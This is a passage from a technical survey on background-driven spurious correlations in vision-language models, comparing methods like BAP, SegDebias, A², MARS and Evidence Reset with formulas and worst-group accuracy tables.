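Vision-language models place all their embeddings in a narrow region, so $c$ is high even for unrelated inputs. For CLIP's text encoder, Zaazou and Thomas report an average similarity of 0.61 between the object word and the background word. The formula gives 0.90 for this value, which is also the score they measured for phrases that combine the two words. A high score can therefore occur even if the model does not add the two embeddings. Zaazou and Thomas do not report the similarity between object and background images, so it is unclear how much that similarity raises the image scores.

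BAP needs only a weaker property, namely that the influence of the background averages out over many scenes. In its first phase, it pastes one object $x_{\text{fg}}$ onto $K$ random backgrounds $b_k$, encodes the results with the original encoder $f^*$, and averages them:

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^*\big(C(x_{\text{fg}}, b_k)\big), \qquad a = \frac{\bar z}{\lVert \bar z\rVert}$$

where $C$ pastes the object onto the background. The vector $a$ is the object's anchor. If embeddings are approximately additive, then before rescaling

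$$\bar z \approx v_{\text{fg}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{bg}}^{(k)} = v_{\text{fg}} + \mu_{\text{bg}} + \epsilon, \qquad \text{Var}(\epsilon) \propto \frac{1}{K}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{bg}}$ is the average background embedding. It is the same for every object, so it cannot help distinguish a waterbird from a landbird. The noise $\epsilon$ comes from the particular backgrounds sampled. BAP normally uses 10 backgrounds, which makes the variance of this noise a tenth of what it would be with one.

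Zaazou and Thomas confirmed the 1/K decay by comparing averages of $K$ background embeddings with the average of 100,000, but averages of independent samples show this decay whether or not scenes are additive. A more informative test compared the anchors with text embeddings. As $K$ grew, the anchors moved closer to the object's name and further from the background names.

The second phase trains a copy of the encoder, $f$. It pastes each object onto new random backgrounds and minimises the distance between the embedding of every resulting image $\hat x_m$ and the object's anchor:

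$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{\langle f(\hat x_m),\, a\rangle}{\lVert f(\hat x_m)\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}$$

The encoder must now give the same duck the same embedding whether it is on a lake, in a forest or in a classroom. Since the target depends only on the duck, the encoder can lower the loss by discarding the background.

This mapping seems to matter more than the averaging. With $K = 1$, the anchor still contains one random background, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.1%. It rose to 90.9% with four backgrounds and 92.1% with 16. A single random background makes the target less precise, but it gives no information about which background the encoder will see in training.

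### Separating the loss from the data

For the Waterbirds test, Zaazou and Thomas trained an encoder on about 5,000 cut-out birds from the photo collection behind Waterbirds, excluding birds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. They froze the encoder and trained a linear layer on the Waterbirds training set, in which either 95% or 100% of birds had the matching background. The control in the table used an encoder trained on the same pasted images, but with an ordinary classification loss. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

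| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder with linear layer | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 72.6% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| DFR | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |
| Control on the same pasted images | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

At 100% correlation, BAP raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 67.3 points. Judging by the control, 46.9 of those points (about 70%) came from the pasted images, and the rest came from the anchors and alignment loss. With SigLIP 2, the pasted images accounted for a larger share of the gain.

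The size of the second part, the gain from the alignment loss, is uncertain because it depends on which CLIP weights are used. Across weights from four sources, the control's worst-group accuracy ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%, while BAP's stayed between 91.1% and 92.2%. The alignment loss therefore added from 4 to 28 points. BAP's consistency is itself an advantage, but the ordinary loss did nearly as well with OpenAI's original CLIP weights.

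The control's weakness may come from the final step, in which Zaazou and Thomas fit a new linear layer on data where the background predicts the class perfectly. The control's classification loss only trains the original classifier to ignore the background, so the embedding can still contain background information that the new layer can use. BAP removes this information from the embedding.

Their measurements support this explanation. They placed the same birds on land and on water, and divided the distance between the two average embeddings by the spread within each set:

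$$\text{BSI} = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}$$

A lower value means the background moves the embedding less. The value was 30.4 for the original CLIP encoder, 9.8 for the control and 2.2 for BAP. AutoBackSwap provides similar evidence. Like the control, it uses an ordinary classification loss on pasted images, but it keeps the final layer it learned from them, and reached 92.2% without minority groups. The encoders differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would keep the control's own final layer, but Zaazou and Thomas report no such result.

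The same reasoning explains why users have to keep the BAP encoder frozen. When Zaazou and Thomas fine-tuned it on the correlated Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy fell sharply. The encoder can relearn the background as easily as it learned it the first time. The encoder also largely loses the ability to recognise scenes.

BAP can help without any training on the task, though less than it does with training. It raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.3% to 72.1% with CLIP, and from 50.9% to 59.1% with SigLIP 2.

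### Tests on real photographs

Roder and Schweighofer tested AutoBackSwap only on pasted and generated pictures. Real photographs are a harder test because the object's appearance also changes with its surroundings. An animal in a forest may be in shade or half hidden by leaves, and a pasted cut-out does not reproduce these effects.

The earliest evidence of this kind is discouraging. Chang and colleagues trained networks to recognize 15 classes of animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested them on pictures from cameras in new locations. Standard training reached an AUC of 70.2%. The best combination of factual and counterfactual images reached 72.3%, about the same as a penalty on input gradients alone (72.2%), and counterfactual images combined with that penalty reached 74.0%. The standard deviations between runs were mostly one to two points.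 The generative network was not trained on such pictures, which may have made the regions it filled in less convincing.

BAP did better on photographs. From CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs in usual and unusual surroundings, Zaazou and Thomas chose two pairs of similar birds, one of them ptarmigans and prairie chickens. In the training set, each species appeared in only one kind of surroundings, and the test set included pictures with the surroundings swapped. An encoder trained on pasted birds improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoder in both pairs, and it also outperformed the control.

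These photographs also show why the anchors need to come from the original encoder. Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but on the two CounterAnimal pairs it was 11.7% and 7.1%. Average accuracy on the pairs was 23.1% and 14.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifiers probably followed the background. Unlike the random vectors, anchors from the original encoder keep different species apart. An encoder can therefore score well on Waterbirds but fail on other birds.

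The vehicle tests differed more from the pasted objects used in training. Zaazou and Thomas trained the encoder on cars, buses, bicycles and other vehicles, but left out trucks and motorbikes. They then trained a linear layer on NICO++ photographs in which, for example, every car was on grass and every truck was on water. BAP raised worst-group accuracy for cars and trucks by 30 points over the original CLIP encoder. It also made the encoder better at telling bicycles from motorbikes, so the encoder had not merely memorised the vehicles it had seen.

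Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, applied recombination to the whole of ImageNet. A segmentation model receives the class name and proposes up to three masks for each picture, and an inpainting model fills the gap behind each one. To choose the best mask, Nauen and colleagues score the resulting cut-out and background with six existing classifiers. If $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that these classifiers give to the correct class $c$, the score is

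$$\log \bar p_c(\text{cut-out}) + \log\big(1 - \bar p_c(\text{background})\big) + \lambda \log\left(1 - \left|\frac{\text{size(cut-out)}}{\text{size}} - \varepsilon\right|\right)$$

The first two terms favour a cut-out that contains the object and a background that does not. The last term discourages cut-outs that are too large. The second term is risky if the classifiers rely on spurious cues. For example, if they recognise ducks by the water, a mask that removes some of the water along with the duck may score higher, and the pasted cut-out then includes water.

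The gains depended on how much other augmentation the training used. With basic augmentation, a mid-sized vision transformer improved from 69.5% to 75.5% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. With the strongest set of augmentations, the same model stayed at 81.9%, while a larger one improved from 79.3% to 82.4%. A ResNet-50 gained only half a point. On benchmarks with unusual pictures, the improvements ranged from about 2 to 19 points. These benchmarks measure average accuracy under several kinds of change, not worst-group accuracy. Nauen and colleagues also vary the size and position of the object, so breaking the link between object and background may account for only part of the improvement.

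## Masking the background at test time

Recombining objects and backgrounds requires retraining, which is impractical for someone who only wants to use a finished model. Such a user can instead leave the model unchanged and hide each image's background before classifying it. This requires no group labels or training images, so it suits zero-shot CLIP. But something has to fill the hidden area, and the model responds to the fill too. Masking has considerably raised worst-group accuracy on some datasets and sharply lowered it on others.

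### Balancing the background between classes

In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) first measured how much the background influences CLIP. For 1,500 images from Waterbirds and CelebA, they encoded the region outside the bird or the hair separately and calculated how much closer it was to one class text than to the other. The full images tended to be closer to the same class text as these regions were.

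Their method, SegDebias, tries to remove this preference. The user names the part of the picture that defines the class, such as "bird". A text-guided detector draws a box around it, and a segmentation model turns the box into a mask $m$. SegDebias then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the background pixels that makes the background equally similar to all class texts:

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(z_\delta, \psi(t_i)\big)-\cos\big(z_\delta, \psi(t_j)\big)\Big]^2, \qquad z_\delta = \phi\big((x+\delta)\odot(1-m)\big)$$

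The search stops when no two similarities differ by more than 0.001. For example, if a lake has a similarity of 0.24 to "waterbird" and 0.20 to "landbird", the altered lake might have 0.22 to both. SegDebias then puts the original bird back and classifies the complete picture as usual.

Wu and Cai compared this with simpler ways of treating the background, using CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder on Waterbirds.

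| Picture given to CLIP | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Bird alone, background masked out | 56.5% | 88.9% |
| Bird with the background filled with noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
| Bird repainted onto a random noisy background | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| SegDebias | 71.6% | 88.2% |

Plain masking removes all the water and forest but achieves less than half of SegDebias's gain. Filling the background with noise gives worse results than leaving the image unchanged. An empty or noisy background evidently still affects CLIP's predictions, and it may match one class text more closely than the other.

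SegDebias balances the background only when CLIP encodes it without the bird. When the bird is restored, the transformer mixes information from both, so the background's contribution may not stay balanced. The results with smaller encoders were much weaker. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4% with ViT-B/16 and from 41.5% to 50.2% with ViT-B/32, while average accuracy fell by 5 and 8 points, respectively.

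The best earlier test-time method in the comparison reached 68.8% with the large encoder, but it requires knowing the spurious cue. SegDebias requires knowing only which part of the image matters, which is usually easier to specify. A method that trains small adapters with group labels reached 86.9%, so avoiding training still means lower accuracy.

On CelebA, where the classes are blond and dark hair, SegDebias kept the hair and altered everything else, including the face. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 81.6%, and average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.1%.

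### Cropping with a small model's attention

*A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) locates the object without needing its name, using the attention of a self-supervised transformer, which is trained on images without labels. The transformer's class token is a vector that collects information from the image patches, and its attention weights show how much it takes from each patch.

Smaller models were generally better at locating the object. On Waterbirds, the smallest DINOv2 model, with 21 million parameters, placed 82.0% of its attention inside the box around the bird, compared with 60.8% for the largest, with 1.1 billion. The smallest model also beat the largest in the four other self-supervised families that Rammohan and colleagues tested, but not in OpenCLIP. Larger models still produce richer embeddings, so A² uses a small model to find the object and a large one to encode it.

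Let $a_d$ be the small model's attention at pixel $d$, averaged over its attention heads. A² places square crops one after another, each where it captures the most attention without overlapping an earlier crop:

$$c_k = \arg\max_{c}\sum_{d\in c} a_d$$

By default, A² uses a 64 × 64 pixel crop and then a 32 × 32 one, in a 224 × 224 picture. The first crop covers 8% of the picture. A² enlarges each crop to full size before the large model encodes it. The zero-shot version classifies the first crop alone, and another version trains a linear layer on the embeddings of both crops.

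The next table gives zero-shot worst-group accuracy with OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. It includes TTR, a method by Lu, Pan and Wang that isolates the object by clustering CLIP's patch embeddings and comparing the clusters with a text prompt. The last row gives worst-class accuracy instead, because that dataset's training and test images have no backgrounds in common.

| Dataset | Full picture | A² | TTR |
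|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 46.9% | 64.5% | 76.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, hard | 82.0% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | 82.1% | 85.4% | 83.6% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.7% |
| MetaShift, eight animals | 58.8% | 54.7% | 49.1% |

TTR did best on Waterbirds, gaining 30 points, but it lost between 6 and 12 points on three of the other four datasets. A² gained less on Waterbirds but lost at most 4.1 points on any other dataset. A comparison on Waterbirds alone would therefore favor TTR despite its larger losses elsewhere.

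With a trained linear layer and DINOv2's largest encoder, the crops raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.8% to 95.3%. DFR, which uses group labels, reached 96.4% with the same encoder. On the eight animals, the crops lowered worst-class accuracy from 75.9% to 70.8%.

Accuracy depends heavily on where the image is cropped. In the comparison of cropping rules on Waterbirds, accuracy was 94.4% when the small model's attention set the crop, 89.9% when the largest model chose it, and 47.4% with random crops. The largest model's crops did worse than the full picture, which gave 92.8%. Crops centred on the annotated box gave 93.8%, so locating the bird more precisely would gain little on this dataset.

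A² works only if the label describes the most prominent object. In CelebA the label describes the hair, which the default attention does not single out, so Rammohan and colleagues had to train a small attention adapter for this dataset.

### One masking method on eight datasets

Zawish and Davy (2026) ran the widest test of masking so far in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, applying one procedure, MARS, to eight datasets. MARS combines masking with token pruning, which drops some of a transformer's patches to reduce computation. However, its segmentation step makes it slower than the unmodified model.

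MARS encodes the image with OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, which gives 256 patch embeddings. It reduces these to three dimensions, smooths them across neighbouring patches and groups them into three clusters. It treats one cluster as the object and blackens all pixels outside it. It then encodes the image again with only 128 of the 256 patches, prioritising those in the object cluster.

MARS identifies the object cluster by comparing each cluster with a general text such as "a photo of a bird". Zawish and Davy chose the cluster with the *lower* similarity to this text when they expected the spurious cue to be in the background. They reversed the rule for CelebA because the cue, gender, is part of the face. Choosing between the rules therefore requires some idea of where the cue is.

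The table gives worst-group accuracy. FastV, the comparison method, also keeps 128 patches, but it selects them by attention and masks nothing. UrbanCars contains images of city and country cars, each usually with a matching background and second object. In OxfordPets, Caltech101 and ImageNet-D, each class is a group.

| Dataset | Unmodified | MARS | FastV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 67.3% | 59.3% |
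| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 40.3% | 26.2% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 64.7% | 75.6% |
| MetaShifts | 86.7% | 52.2% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 26.3% | 85.3% |
| OxfordPets | 52.6% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Caltech101 | 22.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-D | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 50.3% | 31.4% | 51.1% |

MARS gained 16.5 points on Waterbirds and 17.5 on UrbanCars, but lost up to 61 points on other datasets. The harm extended beyond small groups, as average accuracy over the eight datasets fell from 79.9% to 48.2%. On OxfordPets and Caltech101, the masked model misclassified every picture of at least one class.

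On Waterbirds, FastV achieved about half of MARS's improvement without a mask of the bird, reaching 59.3%. Pruning the patches outside the object cluster without blackening any pixels reached 66.3%, and blackening without pruning reached 66.5%. Blackening mattered more on UrbanCars, with 39.3% against 29.0% for pruning alone.

The failure on ImageNet-9 is the most puzzling, because half of its groups have backgrounds from the wrong class, and hiding those backgrounds should help. It probably failed because the clusters often missed the object. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) tested other classifiers on ImageNet-9 pictures that showed only the true foreground. Their average accuracy was about 16 points lower than on the original pictures, whereas MARS lost 61 points on its worst group. The models and measures differ, but the comparison suggests that the missing background explains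 only part of the loss.

Blackening the hidden area also did harm. In a separate run on CelebA, MARS's worst-group accuracy was 17.0% below the unmodified model's in relative terms when it blackened the hidden area, and 5.9% above when it turned that area grey. This may be because a grey picture still shows whether hair is light or dark. SegDebias's result fits this explanation, since it kept the hair and did well, while MARS kept the cluster that best matched the text, which may have been the face. On ImageNet-9, turning the hidden area grey still left accuracy 50.4% below the unmodified model's.

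### Background patches that match the class text

Zawish and Davy report that in every group of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, background patches match the general class text better than the object's patches do. They call this spurious inversion. Because of it, picking the cluster that least matches "a photo of a bird" can find the bird.

Zawish and Davy attribute the inversion to CLIP's training on captioned images. Birds vary greatly in species, pose and colour, while the water behind them looks much the same from picture to picture. The water can therefore become the more consistent sign that the caption mentions a bird, and its patches then match the text better than the bird's own. On CelebA, the face patches match the text better than their surroundings do, so there is no inversion. MetaShifts has 11 kinds of surroundings, and Zawish and Davy suggest that none is stable enough to outrank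 the object reliably.

Another of their experiments supports the account without relying on the clusters. They kept only the 128 patches most similar to the text, as some pruning methods do. If those patches lie on the background, this should discard much of the bird, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds did fall from 50.8% to 18.5%. But the same rule lowered accuracy on seven of the eight datasets, including CelebA, so inversion cannot be the only reason the rule fails.

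The consistency of water may not be the whole cause either. Shi and colleagues found that information leaks between patches, so a patch of lake might match "bird" because it has absorbed information from the duck beside it, even if lakes and birds were unrelated in CLIP's training captions. Encoding the lake without the duck and comparing it with the same text would help to distinguish this leakage from an association learned in training.

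### Predicting when masking will help

Zawish and Davy turn the inversion into a predictor, the Spurious Inversion Metric (SIM). For a dataset $D$ with $G$ groups, let $\bar s_{\text{bg}}(g)$ and $\bar s_{\text{fg}}(g)$ be the average similarities of background and object patches in group $g$ to the general text. Then

$$\text{SIM}(D) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\bar s_{\text{bg}}(g) - \bar s_{\text{fg}}(g)\big)$$

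A positive value predicts that masking will raise worst-group accuracy, and a negative value predicts a drop. The calculation does not use class labels or predictions. It does not need the groups either, since a mixed sample of 200 images per dataset gave the same signs.

SIM was +0.044 on Waterbirds, +0.051 on UrbanCars and +0.025 on MetaShifts, and between −0.016 and −0.024 on the other five. Zawish and Davy count seven of the eight signs as correct, with MetaShifts as the one error. If each sign had an even chance of being right, at least seven successes would occur with probability

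$$\frac{8+1}{2^8} \approx 0.035$$

One of the seven correct predictions is for ImageNet-D, where accuracy was 0% both with and without masking. Zawish and Davy count this tie as a correct prediction of harm. They report that without it, SIM is right on six of seven datasets, and the probability of doing at least that well by chance rises to 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing SIM with even chance is also lenient, because masking mostly does harm. Always predicting harm would be right on six of the eight datasets if the tie counts as harm, and on five of seven if it is excluded.

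A more serious problem is that the definition of the object may fix the sign of SIM in advance. If MARS labels the cluster with the lower text similarity as the object, the background will almost always have the higher average, making SIM positive. Reversing the rule makes it negative. The three datasets with a positive SIM are exactly those where Zawish and Davy expected masking to help because the background is a stable cue. They name only CelebA as an example of the reversed rule, so it is unclear which rule they used for the other four. If the code follows the description, though, the sign mainly reflects their judgement of where the cue lies.

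The tests on other encoders fit this suspicion. Zawish and Davy calculated SIM for six CLIP models on all eight datasets, and its sign on each dataset was the same for all six models. Here they counted a prediction as correct if it picked the better of MARS and FastV, and SIM was correct in 31 of 48 cases. All six MetaShifts predictions were wrong. Eight of the other errors were ties, which this count treats as failures, although the main result treats one as a success. Excluding ties, SIM chose correctly in 31 of 40 cases, while always choosing FastV would have been correct in 27.

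The size of SIM does not reliably show how much to trust it. Zawish and Davy note that MetaShifts had the smallest of the three positive values, and they suggest distrusting values near zero. But the study's largest value, +0.085, was for the biggest encoder on Waterbirds, where MARS scored 12.0% and FastV scored 45.0%.

In practice, SIM would act as a gate, with MARS applied when SIM is positive and FastV otherwise. Across the eight datasets, this policy had a mean worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, much better than applying MARS everywhere but slightly below the 51.1% from using FastV everywhere, without masking. Compared with FastV, the gate gained 8.0 points on Waterbirds and 14.1 on UrbanCars but lost 35.6 on MetaShifts.

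### Cues that persist inside the network

All the methods so far hide the background before the image enters the encoder. Aniraj and colleagues found that masking the internal features instead is less effective, though it would be convenient because the model computes them anyway. Wang and Lu measured how deep in a network feature masking stops working.

They compared two runs of the same classifier. One run used the original picture $x$, and the other used a copy $x'$ without the cue. For Waterbirds, the copy had the same bird on the opposite kind of background. At layer $l$, they took the cells or patches that cover the background in the original run, replaced them with those from the other run, and let the network finish. Let $z_c(x)$ be the score of the class that the network originally predicted, and $z_c^{(l)}$ its score after the replacement. The "withdrawability" of the cue at that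 layer is

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x')}$$

A $W_l$ of 1 means that replacing the background at layer $l$ has the same effect on the score as replacing it in the picture. Suppose the "waterbird" score is 4.0 on a water background and 1.0 on land. If a replacement halfway through the network lowers the score only to 3.7, $W_l$ is 0.3/3.0 = 0.1, and 90% of the water's effect remains.

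Wang and Lu consider a cue locked in at the first of three consecutive layers with values of at most 0.2. They included only pictures in which removing the cue lowered the score by at least 0.5. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last.

| Dataset and network | Pictures with lock-in | Median depth |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 |
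| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 |

In most pictures, therefore, replacing the background's cells any later than a little past the middle of the network no longer removes the background's effect on the prediction. By then the information has spread to other cells and, in a transformer, probably to the class token, which the replacement does not change. Replacing a larger area delayed lock-in but did not prevent it.

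According to the paper's subtitle, classifiers keep using cues after those cues are removed, but this refers to removal inside the network. Replacing the background in the picture gives the full effect by definition, so the result doesn't count against SegDebias or A². It helps explain why masks on a final feature map work poorly. The copies also contain a new misleading background, so the scores measure a change from water to land, not just the absence of water. When Wang and Lu drew the new backgrounds without regard to the bird's class, the depths for individual pictures were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

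A correction called Evidence Reset uses this finding. A small network chooses a layer before lock-in, and another reconstructs what the background cells would contain without the cue. The classifier stays frozen, but both additions need training, and each test picture needs a mask of the cue. The next table averages the results of the two networks. "Matching" is the accuracy on pictures whose cues agree with the class.

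| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, matching | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
| Cue removed from the picture | 85.7% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 96.9% | 73.9% | 96.1% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 97.2% | 77.3% | 96.5% |

Editing the picture lowered accuracy on matching pictures by 5 to 8 points, while Evidence Reset lowered it by less than 2. Wang and Lu conclude that resetting a cue inside the network is better than removing it from the picture. The comparison is confounded because Evidence Reset also trains on the class labels, which could improve accuracy by itself. The edited pictures must also have differed from the cue-free copies used for reference, since the predictions for the two differed noticeably.

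Masks that missed part of the background weakened the correction more than masks that extended beyond it. In a separate test on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with exact masks, 80.9% when the mask extended well beyond the background, and 70.7% when connected pieces making up 40% of the mask were missing. On UrbanCars, resetting only the background raised worst-group accuracy to 68.1%, but the network then relied slightly more on the second object. Resetting both raised worst-group accuracy to 80.1%.

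## Spurious cues that are not confined to a region

Region-level methods depend on a boundary between the cue and the object. Evidence Reset, for example, needs a mask of the cue. Some cues have no such boundary. A scanner may brighten a whole X-ray, and the features that indicate gender in a portrait are part of the face. Varma and colleagues state that they did not design RaVL for global cues such as brightness or gender. Zaazou and Thomas restrict BAP, which trains an encoder on pasted objects, to cues that are spatially separate from the object.

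### Cues without a boundary

Suppose one hospital's scanner multiplies every pixel of an image $x$ by a factor $c$. Cutting out the lungs with a mask $m$ then gives

$$(c\,x) \odot m = c\,(x \odot m)$$

so the cut-out is brighter by the same factor, and a classifier can still tell which hospital it came from. Pasting the lungs onto another background carries the factor along. RaVL's discovery stage would also struggle, because it looks for a kind of region that some images contain and others lack, whereas in a bright image every region is bright. Zaazou and Thomas suggest using BAP against scanner artefacts in medical images, but this could work only for artefacts outside the anatomy.

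A cue can also lie on top of the object, where a mask that keeps the object would keep the cue too. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023) found that many "carton" pictures in ImageNet's training set have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre. When they added a similar transparent watermark to every validation picture, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A CLIP model trained on LAION, a large collection of web images that also contains many watermarked carton pictures, lost only 4.9 points overall but gained 12 points on cartons.

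Image-level methods can be used without locating the cue. Group DRO, resampling and DFR need only labels for the cue's value and enough minority images. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares such methods with edited training images on CelebA, where gender is the cue for hair colour. Worst-group accuracy was 44.8% with standard training, 87.6% with group DRO and 89.9% with DFR. It was 82.4% with ShortcutProbe, which uses only class labels for its validation images, and 49.8% with JTT, which infers the groups from a model's errors.

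Retraining the last layer on automatically edited portraits gave 42.8%, about the same as retraining it on unedited ones. The method correctly identified gender as the cue from the model's mistakes, but it had more trouble changing gender alone. Its automatic checks left no usable gender edit in any of the three runs.

Gender does not cause this difficulty when it is the class and the cue is in the background. Zaazou and Thomas built a dataset in which every man in the training set appears at a construction or excavation site and every woman in a kitchen. A linear classifier on the original CLIP encoder had a worst-group accuracy of 5.3%, and BAP raised it to 74.7%.

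If a global cue has no minority examples, reweighting fails for the same reason as with backgrounds. An edit to the whole image can still help if someone knows how to reproduce the cue. Alavi added four artificial cues to small pictures of cats and dogs, including a colour tint and a faint grating over the whole picture. Each cue agreed with the class in 95% of training images, which left the rarest groups almost empty. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with standard training, 34.4% with group DRO and 43.6% with DFR. Randomising all four cues raised it to 70.9%. This required no mask, but a tint is much easier to randomise than a particular scanner's noise.

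### Errors blamed on the background

The opposite mistake is to blame the background for errors that have other causes. CounterAnimal, the photo collection from which Zaazou and Thomas took their bird pairs, divides pictures of 45 kinds of animal into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy. The drop in accuracy on the hard set is meant to indicate reliance on the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi object that the sets also differ in other ways, such as the flamingos' poses.

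To separate the causes, they measure how much each part of a picture contributes to CLIP's prediction. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), uses K-means to group a transformer's patch embeddings, so that a swan might form one cluster and the water another. It then hides one cluster $C_k$ at a time. In each layer, the attention score $A_{ij}$ determines how much patch $i$ takes from patch $j$. CCI replaces it with

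$$\hat A_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if patch } j \text{ is in } C_k\\ A_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

which gives the hidden patches a weight of zero. Let $s$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the class text, and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster $k$ hidden. The importance of the cluster is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "swan". If hiding the swan lowers this to 0.22, hiding the water lowers it to 0.28, and hiding any other cluster leaves it unchanged, the weights are 0.8 for the swan and 0.2 for the water.

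CCI avoids the side effects of filling a hidden area with black or noise. It blocks the area in every layer, so the hidden pixels also cannot influence the prediction through neighbouring patches. In a standard test that gradually replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noise, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell faster with CCI's ranking than with any other method's. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.181, against 0.246 for the next best method.

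Agarwal and colleagues attributed each error to the animal or the background by measuring how much these maps overlapped with masks of each. For errors attributed to the animal, they used GPT-4o to assess whether the predicted and true classes looked alike. CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background accounted for 6.2% of the errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set, whereas confusion between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, accounted for 60.4% overall. Multiplying the background shares by the error rates gives background errors on 2.0% of easy pictures and 3.4% of hard ones. By this count, the background accounts for only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates.

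That is probably an underestimate, because CCI explains the similarity to the predicted class, not the choice between two classes. Suppose an image of a ptarmigan on grass has a similarity of 0.30 to "prairie chicken" and 0.29 to "ptarmigan". Hiding the bird lowers both by 0.10. Hiding the grass lowers "prairie chicken" by 0.03 and "ptarmigan" by 0.01, so the model would choose the correct class without the grass. The map would still give the bird 77% of the importance, and the error would probably be counted as confusion between similar species.

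Zaazou and Thomas's results on CounterAnimal fit this explanation. For bramblings and bulbuls, BAP raised SigLIP 2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 56.7%, although some of the gain could come from training on birds.

### Varying one factor at a time

The COVAR benchmark in *Concept Regions Matter* tests the causes more directly. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They then made 11 variants of each of the 33,000 resulting images, using four scales, two viewpoints, two flips, a shift, a crop and a rotation. Including these variants, the benchmark has 396,000 images.

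CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on pictures edited to change only the background than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing model may also have altered some objects, so the new backgrounds may not explain the whole drop.

The table shows the accuracy of several models and, in the "background" columns, the percentage of their errors that CCI attributes to the background.

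| Model | New setting: accuracy | New setting: background | New viewpoint: accuracy | New viewpoint: background | Smaller object: accuracy | Smaller object: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 21.8% | 14.5% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 26.1% | 16.8% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO | 63.3% | 25.3% | 34.1% | 27.0% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
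| ViT-H, DFN-5B, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 36.7% | 16.8% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Every model's accuracy fell by more than 25 points when the viewpoint was new, but the share of errors due to the background changed little. Region-level correction would therefore not help much with viewpoint errors. Even in new settings, background errors affect only about 7.5% of ViT-B/16's images (15.6% of the 47.8% it gets wrong). By CCI's count, a perfect background correction could raise accuracy by at most that amount.

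Shrinking the object roughly doubled the background's share in most of these models. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the background, which is plausible because a smaller object offers less detail. But a small object also covers few patches, so a coarse map may overlap poorly with its mask even when the model uses the object. The same problem affects their conclusion that smaller patches reduce background reliance. Of OpenAI's two base-sized models, the one with smaller patches had a lower background share for small objects but a slightly higher one for new settings.

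### The right outline with the wrong label

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and its training data mark exactly where the object is. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda et al., 2026) tested whether this protects the model from a misleading background. The models were trained to label each pixel of a Waterbirds image as landbird, waterbird or background. Within each bird type, 50% of the birds had the matching background in one training set and 95% did in the other. The two training sets were almost equal in size, and the test set had 642 images for each combination of bird type and background.

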